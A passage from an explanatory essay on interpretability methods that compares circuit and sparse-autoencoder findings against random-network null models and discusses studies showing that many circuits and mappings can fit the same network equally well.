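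For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the examples Heap and colleagues list for this model, latents from the trained version scored 0.63 to 0.99, and latents from the control's early layers scored 0.46 to 0.57. The random versions scored lower than the trained ones in the smallest Pythia models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

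The control explains much of this. It fails despite having trained weights, while networks with random weights succeed as long as each token always has the same vector. Consistent vectors are evidently enough for many latents to get a good score. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for instance, one latent responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant gym staff, running shoes or medical simulators. Llama can easily predict where such a latent is active.

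A poor explanation can also score well. One latent in the trained model responded to a fragment of names such as Kreber and Kregen. Llama explained it as the prefix "re-", "often indicating repetition, return, or renewal", and this explanation scored 0.96.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained model, while most latents in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. One latent in layer 20 of the trained model responded to the beginnings of surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and still scored 0.90. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and were easy to explain.

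They claim that a high average score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder's latents reflect learned computation, but they leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. Convincing labels for every part of a circuit likewise don't show that the circuit reflects learned computation.

Heap and colleagues' results also depended on how they randomised the network. Random networks that matched the means and variances of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the network with its original starting weights did. The researchers suggest that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and a matched null model preserves that change.

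### Random circuits in a trained model

Researchers can also randomise the circuit instead of the network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which contains one of the first sets of formal statistical tests for circuits. In their more lenient tests, they compared published circuits with random circuits drawn from the same model and concluded that the published circuits were far from random.

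This comparison shows that a circuit outperforms random circuits from the same model. It can't show that training caused the difference, because the best circuit in a network with random weights would also outperform a random one.

The stricter tests compared each circuit with an ideal. In the equivalence test, the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the prompts. A circuit that did slightly worse on nearly every prompt would fail, even if its average was close to the full model's. In the independence test, researchers removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining network's scores were still statistically related to the full model's. If they were, the circuit had left out something relevant.

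The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. To learn how much effect removing an unnecessary edge typically has, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from one of them. Removing an edge of the original circuit should have a larger effect.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits coded directly into a network | Pass | Pass | Pass |
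| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two coded circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests. But a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the data clearly contradict it, so almost any circuit would pass with few enough prompts.

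The circuits may still be useful despite these failures. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits found in trained models made little difference, so the published versions included more edges than they needed.

### Why several circuits can fit equally well

A circuit can fit better than every random alternative even when other circuits fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals X.

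If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0, A alone still gives the right output, and vice versa. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole network, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No preference for simplicity can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

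GPT-2's backup name movers create a similar problem, as do the interchangeable edges that can make circuits differ between sets of prompts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can fit a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network.

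They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. A neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if you count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if you set the cut-off at 1.5. Each perfect circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

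Starting from the algorithm also failed to single out one explanation. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms by swapping activations between inputs and looking for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

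In networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons. These are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out a good part of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation.

Training networks to compute more gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of valid explanations, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Beyond four gates, the number didn't change significantly. If the same holds for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, they may have fewer valid explanations for their size than these toy networks.

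Méloux and colleagues warn that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they also found the problem in one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which forms a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with the intact earlier layers. But these counts depend on a lenient standard, under which a circuit is valid if it gives the right answers. A test that also compared confidence, or the effects of damage, would exclude some of these circuits.

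### When the mapping does the work

Language models are too large for anyone to check every circuit, so some researchers start with an algorithm and search for its variables in the model's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how this approach can go wrong.

One of their algorithms identifies indirect objects with a single variable, which records the order of the names. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. If Juana gives the mango instead, the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. If the model uses this variable, replacing its value with the value from a sentence with the other order should switch the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

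The variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activation with a reversible function φ, swap a few of the resulting numbers and transform everything back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some entries taken from φ(h_source))

Here h is the original activation and h_source is the activation from the other sentence. Training adjusts φ to maximize accuracy. Usually φ is linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition doesn't require this.

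Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The most important condition is that no two inputs produce the same activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so φ can act as a lookup table. φ can be chosen so that every swap produces an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. φ then carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than a unique label for each input.

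The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so the evidence for random networks is experimental. Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as φ and reached 100% accuracy on indirect objects in Pythia models with random weights. The two smallest models, which never learn the task, fitted the algorithm better before training than after it, so a good fit is hardly evidence of a learned mechanism.

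They did not show that every algorithm can fit in practice. In another task, an algorithm that copied the first input reached only about 50% with every kind of φ they used. They attribute this to the limited size of φ, not to anything missing from the network.

### Narrowing the candidates

One reply is to restrict the mapping φ. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear functions, accuracy in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose roughly as the model got better at the task, and was close to perfect only at the end of training. With the most flexible φ, accuracy was close to perfect throughout training, so the linear version passes the test against a random network but the most flexible one doesn't.

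But this restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and some probably don't always do that. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible φ should be. Researchers debated the same question about probes for years without settling it.

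Another reply is to require more interventions. In the example with two copying nodes, suppose the input is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0, which rules out {B}. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. When an explanation has to fit exactly, extra interventions can eliminate candidates but never add any. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the competing explanations, and the swaps that Sutter and colleagues used did not separate them.

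A pragmatic reply is to judge explanations by how useful they are. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever suits the problem. Similarly, if two circuits predict a model's errors equally well, an engineer may not care which is right. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable. But usefulness should also be tested against a control, because an explanation that seems to help may do no better than one derived from a random network.

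This last reply is less helpful for explaining why training produced a circuit. Suppose two models learn from different texts, and a search returns {A} for one and {B} for the other. Attributing this difference to the texts may be a mistake, since both models could contain both paths. Reporting every circuit that fits about equally well, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would make such mistakes easier to spot.

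### What beating a random network proves

If a circuit clearly outperforms its counterparts in random networks, training made a difference. But training includes the task, the statistics of the text, the optimizer and the order of the examples. A random network lacks the effects of all of them, so the comparison can't show which ones mattered.

For example, random number embeddings favour no particular period, so the Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a trained model's embeddings would easily pass a control test against a random network. Yet these peaks can arise solely from how often each number appears in the training data.

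To find out which part of training mattered, researchers need a null model trained on altered data, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't list. Fu and colleagues in effect built one when they trained a model on text with resampled numbers. That model kept the peaks, but the last digit was no longer readable.

The alteration to the training data has to be narrow. If researchers removed all repetition from a corpus and the induction heads disappeared, the model would probably also have lost the ability to copy, leaving no behaviour for a circuit to explain. The test is more informative if the model trained on the altered text can still do the task, because a change in the circuit then can't simply reflect a lost ability. Researchers also need to train models with several random seeds, since circuits can form in different places even when the text is the same.

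The main obstacle to using altered data is the compute it requires. Randomising a network's weights takes almost no time, so researchers can easily produce 100 null models. With altered data, each null model requires a complete training run, and by the formula above, reaching the 5% threshold takes at least 19 null models. That is feasible for a network with a few million parameters, but for a model with billions, researchers will usually have to use only a handful of runs and look for differences too large to be explained by the random seed.
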